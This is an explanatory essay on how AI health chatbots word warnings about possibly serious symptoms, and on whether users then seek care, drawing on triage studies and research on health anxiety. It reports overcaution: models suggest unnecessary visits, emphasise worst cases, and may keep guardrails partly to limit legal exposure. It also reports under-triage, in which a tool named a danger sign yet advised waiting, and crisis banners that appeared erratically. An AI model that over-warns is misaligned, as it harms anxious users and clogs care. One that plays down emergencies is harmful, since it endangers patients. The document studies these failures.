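# How an AI's Framing of Alarming Possibilities Changes Whether Users Seek Help

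## What has to happen between an AI's warning and a visit to a doctor

People with a health worry now often turn first to AI assistants such as ChatGPT. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

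Many health questions people ask AI are routine ones about lab results, insurance claims or diets. But some people describe a symptom that could be dangerous, and an honest answer then has to mention something frightening. Framing is how the answer presents that possibility (its order, tone, numbers, labels and any action it suggests) while the medical facts stay the same. The main question is whether framing changes help-seeking, which means actually contacting a clinician, an emergency service or a crisis line, not just planning to.

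### One symptom, three answers

Suppose a 52-year-old tells an assistant one evening about a new tightness in the chest when climbing stairs. This is a fairly ordinary user. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 32% of Americans aged 50 to 64 use chatbots for health, and NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over. The assistant might give any of the three answers below, which are invented to compare wordings and are not clinical guidance.

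> **A.** Try not to worry. Tightness like this often comes from a strained muscle or acid reflux. Narrowed heart arteries can cause it too, and they can lead to a heart attack, so it may be worth seeing a doctor.

> **B.** This could be your heart. Tightness on the stairs can mean narrowed heart arteries, and those can lead to a heart attack. A strained muscle or acid reflux often causes the same feeling, but you cannot assume that is all you have. You could be in real danger.

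> **C.** This could be your heart, and a doctor needs to check it today. Tightness on the stairs can mean narrowed heart arteries, which can lead to a heart attack, though a strained muscle or acid reflux often causes the same feeling. Call your doctor's office now and ask for an appointment today. If the office is closed or has no openings today, go to the nearest emergency department. If the tightness comes on at rest, or lasts more than five minutes after you stop, call 911.

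All three answers give the same two common, harmless causes of the symptom, the same dangerous cause, and what the dangerous one can lead to. Answer A reassures and puts the warning at the end. Answer B only raises alarm. Answer C gives the serious possibility along with what to do, where and when. Its last sentence is safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek care, how soon and where.

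C differs from A in order, tone and instructions, so if more people went to a doctor after C, the comparison wouldn't show which difference was responsible. Comparing B with C is a better test of the instructions, because both mention the heart first. But C also says "today", which is arguably a medical judgement that B lacks, so anyone who tests such answers on real users has to decide whether timing is part of the wording or part of the advice.

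### Five steps from the answer to care

For any of these answers to get the 52-year-old to a doctor, the person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe that it applies to them, intend to act on it, and be able to act. The idea of such a chain is much older than chatbots. UNC School of Medicine's *Information Processing Paradigm* describes persuasive messages as working through attention, comprehension and acceptance, and The Communication Initiative credits the social psychologist William McGuire with a twelve-step version that starts with exposure to the message.

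A warning can be hard to notice because chatbot answers tend to contain a lot of information. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of how well chatbots triage patients' messages (decide what level of care a person needs and how soon), reproduces an answer that ChatGPT-5.5 gave in May 2026 to a user who felt dizzy and asked what to do. The answer first suggested sitting down and sipping water, then listed a dozen accompanying signs that would justify calling 911, then gave ordinary causes such as a skipped meal, and only at the very end asked whether the user felt faint or could walk steadily. Everything in the answer was relevant, but Hua and colleagues judged that the closing questions were the right next step and that a dizzy person could easily miss them. Answer A has the same fault on a smaller scale, because a reader who stops after two sentences has learned only about muscles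 and reflux.

To understand a warning, a user has to know what the words mean and how soon to act. Plain language helps with the words, and many people need it. Hua and colleagues cite a 2006 report on a national literacy assessment in which 12% of US adults had proficient health literacy and 36% had basic or below-basic skills. But someone could follow every word of answer A and still not know whether "take a look" means tonight or at the next annual check-up.

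Then the person has to accept that the warning is about them. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) describes a woman in Indonesia whose family put her sudden loss of vision down to fatigue. Her daughter, in San Francisco, entered the symptoms into ChatGPT, which warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, the reading supported the warning, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this story to show its product at its best, so it doesn't show how often warnings lead to this result. It does suggest that a warning can be hard to believe without a way to check it. The mother's reading showed that the warning applied to her, and the 52-year-old has no comparable test at hand. If the tightness fades on the landing, a strained muscle becomes the easier explanation to believe.

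The data often show only what users intend to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* covers 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free public symptom checker that asks about symptoms and returns possible causes and an urgency level. There are five levels: self-care, a routine outpatient visit, an urgent outpatient visit, going to the emergency room, or an ambulance. The researchers recorded what users said they intended to do next but did not observe who sought care.

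Whether a user can act on a warning depends mostly on things that wording can't change. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, and that more than 580,000 health messages a week come from places more than a half-hour drive from a general hospital. Money and embarrassment also get in the way. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* reports that, among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, 14% could not pay for one, and 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person. C helps a little by naming somewhere to go if the office is closed, as it will be at nine in the evening, but it doesn't help with the cost.

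### How an accurate answer can still fail

Because the steps come one after another, their losses multiply. Let each probability be the share of people who pass a step among those who passed the one before:

P(care) = P(notice) × P(understand) × P(believe) × P(intend) × P(able to act)

Even if an AI's warning is accurate and the success rate at each step is fairly high, most people may not reach care. If, for illustration, 80% of the people who reached each step completed it, then of 100 people who received the warning, 80 would notice it, 64 would also understand it, 51 would believe it applied to them, 41 would intend to act, and 33 would reach care (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

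Perfecting one step has a limited effect. If everybody noticed the warning and the other four steps stayed at 0.8, 41 of the 100 people would reach care. The weakest step has the most room for improvement. If only 40% of those who intend to go are able to, at most 40 of the 100 would see a doctor, even if the warning's wording got everyone through the first four steps.

A change of wording can also help one step and hurt another. Suppose an alarming opening raises noticing from 0.8 to 0.95, but some readers find it overblown and belief drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The total falls from 33 to 29. An experimenter who measured only whether people noticed the warning would have called this an improvement. Something like this could happen with answer B, but whether alarm lowers belief would have to be tested.

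The model is crude and leaves out people who would have seen a doctor without asking an assistant anything, as well as people who go without being convinced because a spouse insists. So 33% would not be the effect of the warning, even if the 0.8s were real. Measuring that effect would require comparing people who got the warning with similar people who got a different answer or none. A conversation also gives people another chance to understand the warning, since someone who did not understand "narrowed heart arteries" can ask what it means.

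### Correct advice and effective wording

So far we have assumed that the AI's answer is right. Whether it is right and whether its wording changes what people do are separate questions, though discussions of chatbot safety often confuse them.

Triage errors consist of advising less urgent care than a case needs (under-triage) or more urgent care than it needs (over-triage). Telling the 52-year-old to mention the tightness at a check-up in the spring would be under-triage, and advising an ambulance for a sore shoulder after a day of gardening would be over-triage. The standard is what a competent clinician would advise on the facts available at the time, so advising the 52-year-old to see a doctor is correct even if the cause turns out to be reflux.

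Both errors were common in an early test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health version of ChatGPT, launched in January 2026. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) describes the study, by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York. They wrote 60 hypothetical patient cases, had three physicians set the right urgency for each, and ran every case in 16 variations that changed details such as the patient's sex or insurance. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies and over-triaged nearly 65% of the nonurgent cases. In one asthma case, it correctly identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but advised waiting. OpenAI objected that single prompts don't reflect how people use the tool, which is in longer conversations where they can answer follow-up questions.

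OpenAI has since reported better figures. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), it announced that a newer model was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. In July, an OpenAI vice president told reporters that on the company's own evaluations the latest models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary escalation 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. On the cases that Hua and colleagues built from medical dialogues, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care for 8 of the 51 messages that called for it. With a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, it failed on 5. These results come from different cases, so they don't show a trend. The differences mostly show how much a model's score depends on which cases the tester chooses.

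All of these scores measure only the text of the answer, so a correct answer counts as a success even if the user reads it and does nothing.

Persuasive wording helps users only if the triage behind it is right. If the triage is wrong, wording that reliably gets people to seek care sends more of them to the wrong place. Wording that reliably calms people also depends on correct triage. A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's recommendations delayed his care for a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. If the allegation is true, wrong advice got through every step of the chain. According to Fierce Healthcare, OpenAI's vice president replied that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions. That is a fair point about causation in general, though a defendant would be expected to make it.

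Polls ask about behaviour, but their results don't show what the AI's answers said or how they were worded. Fourteen percent of recent users told Gallup that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days, which projects to about 14 million US adults. Some of those visits were presumably unnecessary. Among people who used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a provider. Hutnyan's September 2026 commentary, *Patient use of AI chatbots*, describes current knowledge about patients who use these tools on their own as "next to nothing".

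### Three views of what the assistant should do

Without direct evidence, people disagree about which answer the 52-year-old should get. One view is that an assistant should raise the serious possibility even when it is unlikely, because a missed heart attack does so much more harm than an unnecessary appointment. The opposite view is that assistants already warn too much, which frightens healthy people, fills clinics and leads everyone else to skim the warnings. A third view is that a warning works only when it shows people what to do. This view draws on the theory that fear moves people to act when they also believe the remedy is effective and within their reach.

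Those who want fewer warnings can also point to developers' motives. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a chatbot that patients could use before a doctor's visit, notes that safety guardrails in health conversations protect users and also limit developers' legal exposure. If so, the amount of warning in an answer may partly reflect what protects the company. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients using language models over time, offers a small illustration of the action view. One participant consulted two models, and both stressed that her problem was severe and recommended an immediate examination with an otoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into the ear. She promptly sought care, but she had received the warning and the recommendation together, so her case cannot show which one led her to go.

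The views differ on three points in the chain. The first is whether fear drives people away. If it does, answer B may lose people at the belief step or make them drop the subject, and warning more often could backfire. The second is whether users still take warnings in once every answer has one. The case for frequent warnings depends on users taking in the thousandth roughly as well as the first. The third is whether people who have taken a warning in go on to act. People who hold the action view expect a wide gap between B and C, while someone who thinks the alarm itself makes people act would expect a narrow one.

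Experiments could in principle settle all of that, but not which outcome should count. Someone concerned with missed heart attacks will accept many fruitless appointments to prevent one, but someone who runs an emergency department, or who has spent a week frightened by a pulled muscle, may weigh the two differently. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still choose different answers for the 52-year-old.

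## The view that assistants should warn even when the danger is unlikely

People who want more warnings point out that an unneeded medical visit usually takes a few hours and some money, while a missed emergency can kill. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinical protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute heart problems already deliberately accept false alarms to miss fewer emergencies.

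An assistant should also be cautious because it can rely only on what the user types. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two people in an experiment who asked a chatbot about the same life-threatening headache. One called it the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go straight to the emergency room. The other left those words out, and the chatbot suggested aspirin and staying at home. Thomas Schenk, a doctor and chief medical officer at the care-management company Paradigm, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that users may not know enough to give a model the facts it needs, so models "need to err on the side of caution".

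### How likely is likely enough

Decision theory turns this into a rule. Let p be the chance that the person has a serious illness that needs care. Let L_miss be the loss if the person is ill and the assistant doesn't advise care, and L_false the loss if the person is well and it does. Correct advice costs nothing in this simple version. Advising care then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false, and not advising it has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Advising care is the better choice when

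(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss

which rearranges to

p > p\* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold p\* is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, p\* is 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 199 times as bad, p\* is 1/200, or 0.5%. In that last case, if one of 200 people with the same symptom is seriously ill, sending all of them to a doctor wastes 199 visits, and sending none of them causes one miss, which by assumption is equally bad.

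For the 52-year-old with tightness on the stairs, the chance of heart disease is surely well above 0.5%, so the rule favours a visit under almost any weighting. The weights matter more for symptoms that are nearly always harmless. Suppose a type of headache has a 1% chance of being caused by a brain bleed. Someone who sets the ratio at 199 to 1 would send the person to be checked, but someone who sets it at 10 to 1 would not.

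No one can look up the ratio between L_miss, the loss from missing a real danger, and L_false, the loss from a false alarm. L_miss should include only the harm that prompt care would have prevented. L_false depends on what the assistant advises, since an unnecessary ambulance is a far greater loss than an unnecessary phone call. Each level of care therefore has its own probability threshold, and an assistant could reasonably suggest calling a nurse at a probability that wouldn't justify calling 911.

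### The ChatGPT Health stress test

The main evidence that assistants can warn too little comes from the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with 60 vignettes (written cases that stand in for real patients), two for each of 30 scenarios in 21 clinical areas. One vignette in each pair gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as lab results. Each vignette had 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as poor insurance, and whether the message included someone else's opinion of the symptoms. This produced 960 responses, all collected between 9 and 11 January 2026, when the tool ran on GPT-5-mini.

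Each response had to include one of four levels of care. The physicians who set the correct levels largely agreed, but for half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, for which they accepted only one.

| Correct level of care | Vignettes | Responses that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93% |
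| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48% |

The tool's errors tended towards moderate urgency. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged home-care cases in 83 of 128 responses, mostly advising a scheduled appointment and never an emergency department. Someone who thinks a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm would worry far more about the 33 under-triaged responses than about the 83 over-triaged ones.

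The tool did well when the emergency was obvious. In an additional set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recommended the emergency department every time.

The tool did worst on asthma, which accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient was a wheezing 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide in the blood was slightly raised, a warning sign that the tool mentioned in its explanation but discounted, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five misses were cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which the tool described as early or mild. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognised classic emergencies but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was progressing.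 In the asthma case, the tool mentioned the danger without warning the patient to act on it, so a patient who followed its recommendation would have waited.

Some prompts included a remark such as a friend saying the problem was nothing serious, and others included a false alarm. In borderline vignettes, which had two acceptable levels, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% with these remarks. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, the direction emphasized in the study's abstract, and nearly all the responses that shifted after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The remarks had no significant effect in the clear-cut cases, so they don't explain the missed emergencies.

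The researchers also tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner linking to the 988 crisis line, but the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one 27-year-old who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message added normal lab results. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". "Erratic" is probably more accurate, since the researchers told referees in the study's *Peer Review File* that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity. Erratic alerts are still a serious problem. Showing the banner to someone who doesn't need it does almost no harm, so the threshold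 for showing it should be close to zero.

### How much of the result comes from the test

The finding that 52% of emergencies were under-triaged comes from four vignettes about two illnesses. One referee pointed out that changing the patient's details hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses weren't 960 separate tests. The 52% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses.

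OpenAI objected that real conversations have several turns and, in a statement to Healthcare Brew, called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that a tool that misses emergencies when given clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with patients' incomplete accounts. Both points are plausible, since a follow-up question might bring out the missing fact and a frightened user might never mention it. The study can't settle this because its prompt told the tool to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

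Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They gave six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the 60 vignettes without the added remarks and barriers. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. (ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four in this basic version.) The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter.

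The 50% is less alarming than it looks because every one of those misses was advice to get care the same day. The judges had to place that advice at "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had nothing closer. For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this safe, and didn't share the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay care in either case. Part of the dispute over AI triage therefore comes from doctors disagreeing about how urgent the asthma case is.

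Conditional advice isn't always good enough, though. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a case similar to the 52-year-old's, in which a patient with known heart disease reported occasional chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model answered that the symptoms fitted anxiety, then listed warning signs that would justify emergency care. Clinicians judged this a triage mistake because the urgent advice came second and applied only if further symptoms appeared. In the ketoacidosis answers, the advice to be seen that day applied to everyone, and only the choice of where to go was conditional. Someone who wants generous warnings can accept that kind of answer but should object to the one about chest tightness.

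### Do the models recognise the emergency?

A model might miss an emergency because it can't tell how urgent the case is, or because something goes wrong between the assessment and the advice. To find out which, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internals of three small open models, Gemma 3 in two sizes and Qwen3-8B. An earlier version had a bolder title, *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge: Where apparent LLM triage failures originate*.

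The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell emergencies from other cases using only the models' internal activity. While a model was processing the patient's description, the classifiers scored between 0.95 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Just before the model chose its answer letter, the scores fell to 0.87 and 0.84 for the two Gemma models and to 0.53 for Qwen. Information about urgency was present early on, but before the models answered it had weakened in the Gemma models and vanished in Qwen.

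This weakening explains little of the ChatGPT Health result. The scores fell about as much when the models were about to answer in free text, so the weakening can't by itself account for a difference between formats. Multiple choice lowered accuracy only in the smaller Gemma model and raised it in the other two. When the researchers altered the internal features linked to the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. None of the three models is the one behind ChatGPT Health. The tool named the warning sign in its asthma explanation, which is more direct evidence that it had picked up the relevant fact.

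Yamin and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the models recognise danger but weigh a missed emergency badly against an unnecessary referral. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From the two answers they inferred how much worse the model was treating the first mistake than the second. GPT-5-mini's probabilities ranked the Mount Sinai cases well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

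That is the best available support for putting the threshold rule into practice, because it suggests that a developer can make some models more cautious just by stating the priorities. But the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, though the researchers couldn't test the product itself. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often the events happened. A threshold of 0.5% requires much more precision than one of 10%, since the assistant has to tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance, and 60 vignettes aren't enough to test whether any model can do that.

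### Results for newer models

Several tests cover models newer than the one in the Mount Sinai study. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of patients' questions about breathing problems, covers three such models. The table lists the model for each figure.

| Model | Cases | Under-triaged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
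| ChatGPT Health (GPT-5-mini) | 4 emergency vignettes, 16 conditions each | 52% | Ramaswamy and colleagues |
| Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The same 4 vignettes, original prompt | 17% | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| The same six models | The same 4 in patients' words, free-text answers | 50%, all advised same-day care | Fraile Navarro and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same 4 vignettes, 16 conditions each | 0–6% | Yamin and colleagues |
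| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions | 8% | *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | The same respiratory questions | 16% | Same benchmark |
| Grok 4.1 | The same respiratory questions | 22% | Same benchmark |

The newer models generally do better on the Mount Sinai vignettes, except for the free-text figure, which is largely due to the scale. Triage can also improve without more alarm. On the respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 had the fewest misses of the three models and, by a small margin, the fewest over-triaged answers. A model that distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones more accurately can reduce both errors, whereas lowering the threshold for warning reduces misses but increases false alarms.

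### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Supporters of more warnings can also cite research on errors of omission, or failures to recommend something the patient needs. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists and other physicians rated how much good or harm 4,249 possible actions would do. Across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, compared with 37% for a hypothetical adviser who recommended nothing.

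The 80% figure is weaker support for frequent warnings than it appears. The questions came from doctors, the problems were mostly not urgent, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. The raters were told to consider only medical harm and ignore financial costs to the patient or the health system. This leaves out much of what makes a false alarm bad, though an unnecessary trip to the emergency room could still count as an error. Wu and colleagues show that incomplete advice can be dangerous, but they didn't test whether adding a warning to every answer would make patients safer.

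*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of harmful omissions, also supports this view. All six models tested had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by bad advice. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for bad advice.

### What happens if people don't follow the advice

The threshold rule assumes that people do what the assistant recommends. Suppose instead that a warning raises the share of ill people who seek care by a, and the share of healthy people who do so by b. The threshold becomes

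p\* = b × L_false / (b × L_false + a × L_miss)

If a warning increases the share of people who seek help equally among the ill (a) and the healthy (b), the threshold stays the same. A warning that half of users ignore is still worth giving, because those who ignore it don't make unnecessary visits either. But if a warning raises the share who seek help by 60 percentage points among the healthy and only 20 among the ill, then at a ratio of 199 to 1 the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If fear makes ill people less likely to go, a is negative and the warning does harm however likely the illness is.

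The rule also leaves out how each warning affects users' response to the next one. In a hypothetical group of 20 users with real emergencies, an assistant that warns at the slightest risk flags all 20, but its users have seen so many warnings that only 40% act on them, and 8 people reach care. A more selective assistant misses 4 of the emergencies, but if 80% of the other 16 users act on its warning, about 13 reach care.

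## The view that assistants warn too much

People who want fewer warnings think the threshold rule underestimates L_false, the harm from a false alarm. Besides wasting a visit, an unneeded warning can frighten someone for weeks, take up an appointment that another patient needed, and make the next warning easier to ignore. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this problem over-alignment, which means training a model so strongly to avoid harm that its caution becomes harmful.

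People who hold this view worry mainly about users with health anxiety (persistent, excessive worry about being ill) or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They argue that too much caution can lead these users to see doctors repeatedly and have tests that carry their own risks. It can also keep people from getting care, since someone who fears contamination may avoid clinics.

Guo and colleagues also suspect that some of the caution is meant to protect companies. Hardly anyone sues over a week of needless worry. But a warning that protects the company may also protect the patient, so the motive doesn't determine whether the warning is right.

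They anticipate the reply that caution does the least harm across all users. They answer that this harms anxious people to keep everyone else safe, and that anxious people make up a large share of those who ask. They cite studies in which 30% to 50% of people researching health questions online had health anxiety. They also think the trade-off is avoidable, because the phrasing of a question often reveals anxiety and a good model could adapt to it.

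### The reassurance loop

Someone with health anxiety notices a sensation, fears an illness and checks, perhaps by taking their pulse, searching for the symptom or asking a chatbot. The check brings brief relief. Because the relief followed the check, the person comes to believe that the threat needed checking, and they check again at the next twinge. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, reviewed 25 studies of cyberchondria, the online form of this loop. They describe it as a safety behaviour, which people use to feel safe but which keeps the fear going, and suggest that it persists because it brings relief only some of the time.

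In OCD, the loop can start with a doubt that no answer removes. One of Guo and colleagues' test questions came from a user who had passed a dog on the road, wasn't sure whether it had touched them, and asked about rabies. Even if an assistant truthfully answers that the risk is very low, the user can still ask whether it is zero.

*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) follows the loop through three years of ChatGPT conversations by its first author, who has panic disorder. In one conversation, he repeatedly reported his blood pressure, then said he had measured it more than 30 times in half an hour. ChatGPT told him to stop and to follow his doctor's advice on when to measure. In another, he had taken a prescribed sedative and his panic was easing when ChatGPT listed the drug's serious reactions, which gave him new signs to watch for. The study covers only one person, who did all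 the coding himself, so it can show how a reply restarts the loop but not how often.

The list of drug reactions was a form of safety-netting, like the last sentence of answer C. Most people can use such a list to decide when to act, but someone caught in the loop may also use it as a list of things to check. Pan and colleagues propose that chatbots give such users a stopping point, but that can fail too. ChatGPT once told the first author that he could stop monitoring if his readings stayed within a certain range for 48 to 72 hours. When he asked whether his blood pressure was now stable, ChatGPT said it was, then gave him another set of criteria.

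Replacing warnings with reassurance wouldn't solve this, because reassurance is part of the loop. For that reason, Guo and colleagues counted direct reassurance as neither good nor bad. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test scenario about a teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone and already has an appointment. She says that reassurance helps for "maybe twelve minutes" and asks for company, not solutions. A warning could hardly make her more likely to seek care, so it would have almost no benefit to justify the fear it caused. Another language model, acting as judge, gave GPT-4.1 a score of 9.0 and the newer GPT-5 a score of 4.5 for holding back advice in this scenario.

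### What happened with web searches

The worry about excessive warnings predates chatbots. In *Cyberchondria*, Microsoft researchers White and Horvitz (2009) compared how often web pages linked common symptoms to harmless and serious causes. For chest pain, heart attack accounted for 37% of the combined mentions of heart attack, indigestion and heartburn in the top ten results of a general search engine, but 10% on a specialist health site. For headache, brain tumour accounted for 26% in the general search results, although only about one American in 10,000 develops one in a given year.

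They then examined the logs of 8,732 people who had searched for at least one of 12 common symptoms. In 5.3% of 11,158 sessions, the search escalated to a serious illness or to more alarming terms, and in 7.4% it moved to a common explanation. Those figures are too low, because the automated matching covered only some pairs of symptom and illness. When the researchers read 250 of the remaining sessions and extrapolated, the shares rose to about 33% and 25%, though this looser count included sessions where the illness came before the symptom. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether people were frightened or just curious.

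White and Horvitz also surveyed 515 Microsoft employees, about 24% of whom said that web content had tipped them into booking an appointment they would probably not have made otherwise. Of those 122 people, 73% said the appointment reassured them that their worries were unjustified. Whether the extra appointments were wasteful depends partly on how many of the other 27% needed care, which the survey didn't record. If a third of them did, about 9% of the extra appointments were useful. That is roughly the threshold for booking an appointment for someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and far above the threshold for someone who puts the ratio at 199 to 1.

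Later research suggests that the effect of checking symptoms online depends on how anxious people already are about their health. Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick, Walton and Fallon, in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking and people with low health anxiety felt relieved. Longer use was also associated with more anxiety during and after checking. This doesn't show that the time online made people more anxious, because worried people may search for longer. The same problem affects the correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety that *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (2026) cites from meta-analytic research.

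*Use of Web-Based Health Services* (Eichenberg and Schott, 2019) reports a survey of 471 people, more than 40% of whom had at least some symptoms of hypochondria. Compared with the other respondents, those with symptoms used the internet more for health, rated most online health services as more reliable, and thought they were more likely to go from doctor to doctor. If they respond to chatbots in the same way, a warning will affect worried healthy people more than ill people who think they are fine. In the threshold rule, b would then be larger than a, and the assistant should warn less readily. But the survey didn't compare healthy people with ill ones, so we can only guess at the size of any such gap.

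Chatbots could make the loop worse or better than search engines did. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) suggests that quick, fluent and personal answers make it easier to keep asking, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' first author trusted ChatGPT's explanations more than search results and felt less caught in the cycle of looking up illnesses and comparing them with his own sensations.

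### How often assistants are too cautious

Guo and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model in August 2025 with 21 questions. Two team members with current or past OCD supplied the worries behind the questions, which didn't mention any mental health condition. One of the people who made the questions tagged the answers without seeing which model wrote them, and a second rater tagged a sample of ten. The last column of the table gives the raters' agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

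| Tag | Gemini | ChatGPT-5 | Qwen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an unnecessary medical visit | 11 of 21 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Emphasises the worst case | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Advises watching for symptoms | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Acknowledges that the risk is low | 13 | 20 | 21 | 0.62 |

Some of Gemini's answers were poor. It told the user who had passed the dog to treat any area exposed to saliva and to contact medical authorities right away. Another user described chest pain that doctors had judged benign more than 20 times, and said the doctors had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini suggested seeing a provider if worried. ChatGPT said the pain didn't call for the emergency room, suggested ways to manage the anxiety and longer-term care, and added what to do about new or severe symptoms. The right amount of warning depends heavily on what has already been ruled out,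 and ChatGPT's answer would be dangerous for the 52-year-old, whose tightness is new and whom no doctor has examined.

The test is a weak measurement. Average kappa was 0.53, and the two raters hardly agreed about advice to watch for symptoms. The perfect score for unnecessary visits rests on a single tagged answer, and no clinician judged which visits were unnecessary. The test also measured only excess caution, so a model that never sent anyone to a doctor would have had a perfect record on unnecessary visits. Since no users took part, the results can't show that any of these answers made someone more anxious or changed what they did.

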